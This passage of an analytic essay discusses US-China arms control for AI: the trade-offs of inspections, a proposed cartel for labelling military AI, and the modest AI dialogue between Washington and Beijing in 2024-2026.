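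The leader could also share what AI produces. New medicines or cheap energy would make American success less threatening to China, but Washington could withdraw a share of the profits or remote access to a model at any time. Chips and model weights are more reassuring because the recipient can keep them. That also makes them riskier to give, because China could use them for weapons or to overtake the United States, which would give Americans a preventive motive of their own. American policy is moving in the opposite direction, with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

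### Inspections that reveal too much

Any limit needs a way to catch cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. In Iraq during the 1990s, for example, UN inspections thorough enough to find hidden weapons also helped American intelligence learn about Saddam Hussein's security forces.

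The earlier example of a secret project shows how this could prevent an agreement. If the rival could not detect the project, it would attack so often on suspicion that the rising state could expect only about 3.3. With inspections good enough to make the project not worth the risk, the rising state could expect 4.5.

But suppose the inspectors also learned about the rising state's weaknesses. For each percentage point this added to the rival's chance of winning a war, the rising state would have to concede about 0.09 more. If inspections added more than about 13 points, it would do better to refuse them and live with the suspicion. The inspected state bears this loss, and when both states accept inspections, the one with more secrets to lose gives up more.

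Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. A bank and an army may use the same model, so checking its military uses could reveal code, training data and business secrets throughout the economy. By contrast, inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft.

Unlike Vaynman and Volpe, Katzke and Futerman expect an attempt to build superintelligence to be a huge, distinctive project with few links to the rest of the economy, which would make it relatively easy to verify. This could be true of a crash programme run by a government. For now, the most capable models come from companies that sell them to millions of customers, which is closer to Vaynman and Volpe's view. An agreement that limited the total number of chips without inspecting how they are used would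 expose fewer secrets, but it would restrict hospitals and businesses along with weapons research.

### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe want to make AI's military uses easier to recognise, rather than limit AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and networks, or explain their decisions in a form that inspectors could check. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

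Governments have made such distinctions clearer before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, missiles were mostly in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so governments could tell them apart by satellite. They had chosen these arrangements for practical reasons, and the benefit to arms control was unintended.

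Companies would bear much of the cost of compliance. Vaynman and Volpe think the companies would join anyway to win government contracts and keep their markets, as American chemical companies did when they accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exclusion could have cost that industry $600 million a year.

The cartel would suit a gradual competition better than a race for a decisive advantage. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that it can work only if a secret lead would be brief, cheating would bring only a limited advantage, and the rules don't expose companies' private information. Where those conditions hold, the motive for preventive war is already fairly weak. The rules would also miss a general-purpose model that a company used to improve its own AI, which may be what a rival fears most. If governments came to trust the labels, a state would gain more by hiding an unlabelled weapon.

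### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US-China talks on AI are much more modest than any of these agreements. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about losing control of AI as largely theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the countries' leaders nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

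In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would use it to seek ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. At their Washington summit in September, the leaders agreed on a safety channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House planned for the dialogue to meet by November.

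On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

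An alert channel requires little of either side, and it could prevent a government from mistaking a rogue AI or a criminal attack for an act of war. It works only if each side believes the other's messages. A state could use the channel to deny sabotage it had carried out, or treat a rival's silence as evidence of guilt. Exchanging test methods would help each government understand the other's public results, but would not show what either country was developing in secret. The promise to keep people in control addresses accidental escalation more than the fear of falling behind, and neither country has said how the other could check that it is being kept.

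Nothing in these accounts limits how fast either side develops AI or guarantees the loser a future. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the same day that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The new American rule on foreign data centres also took effect that day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes warm relations between the leaders but no major breakthrough, and says China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions.

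MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the dialogue should stay modest, with technical experts and senior officials exchanging good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI but not negotiating over export controls or access to American models. This may be the best way to keep the talks going, and officials who cooperate on small problems will find it easier to reach one another in a crisis. But their proposal leaves out the chip controls, which are the main way American policy now gives China a preventive motive. Chinese officials raised the controls in 2024 and have more reason to do so now. The two leaders have another chance to discuss them at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
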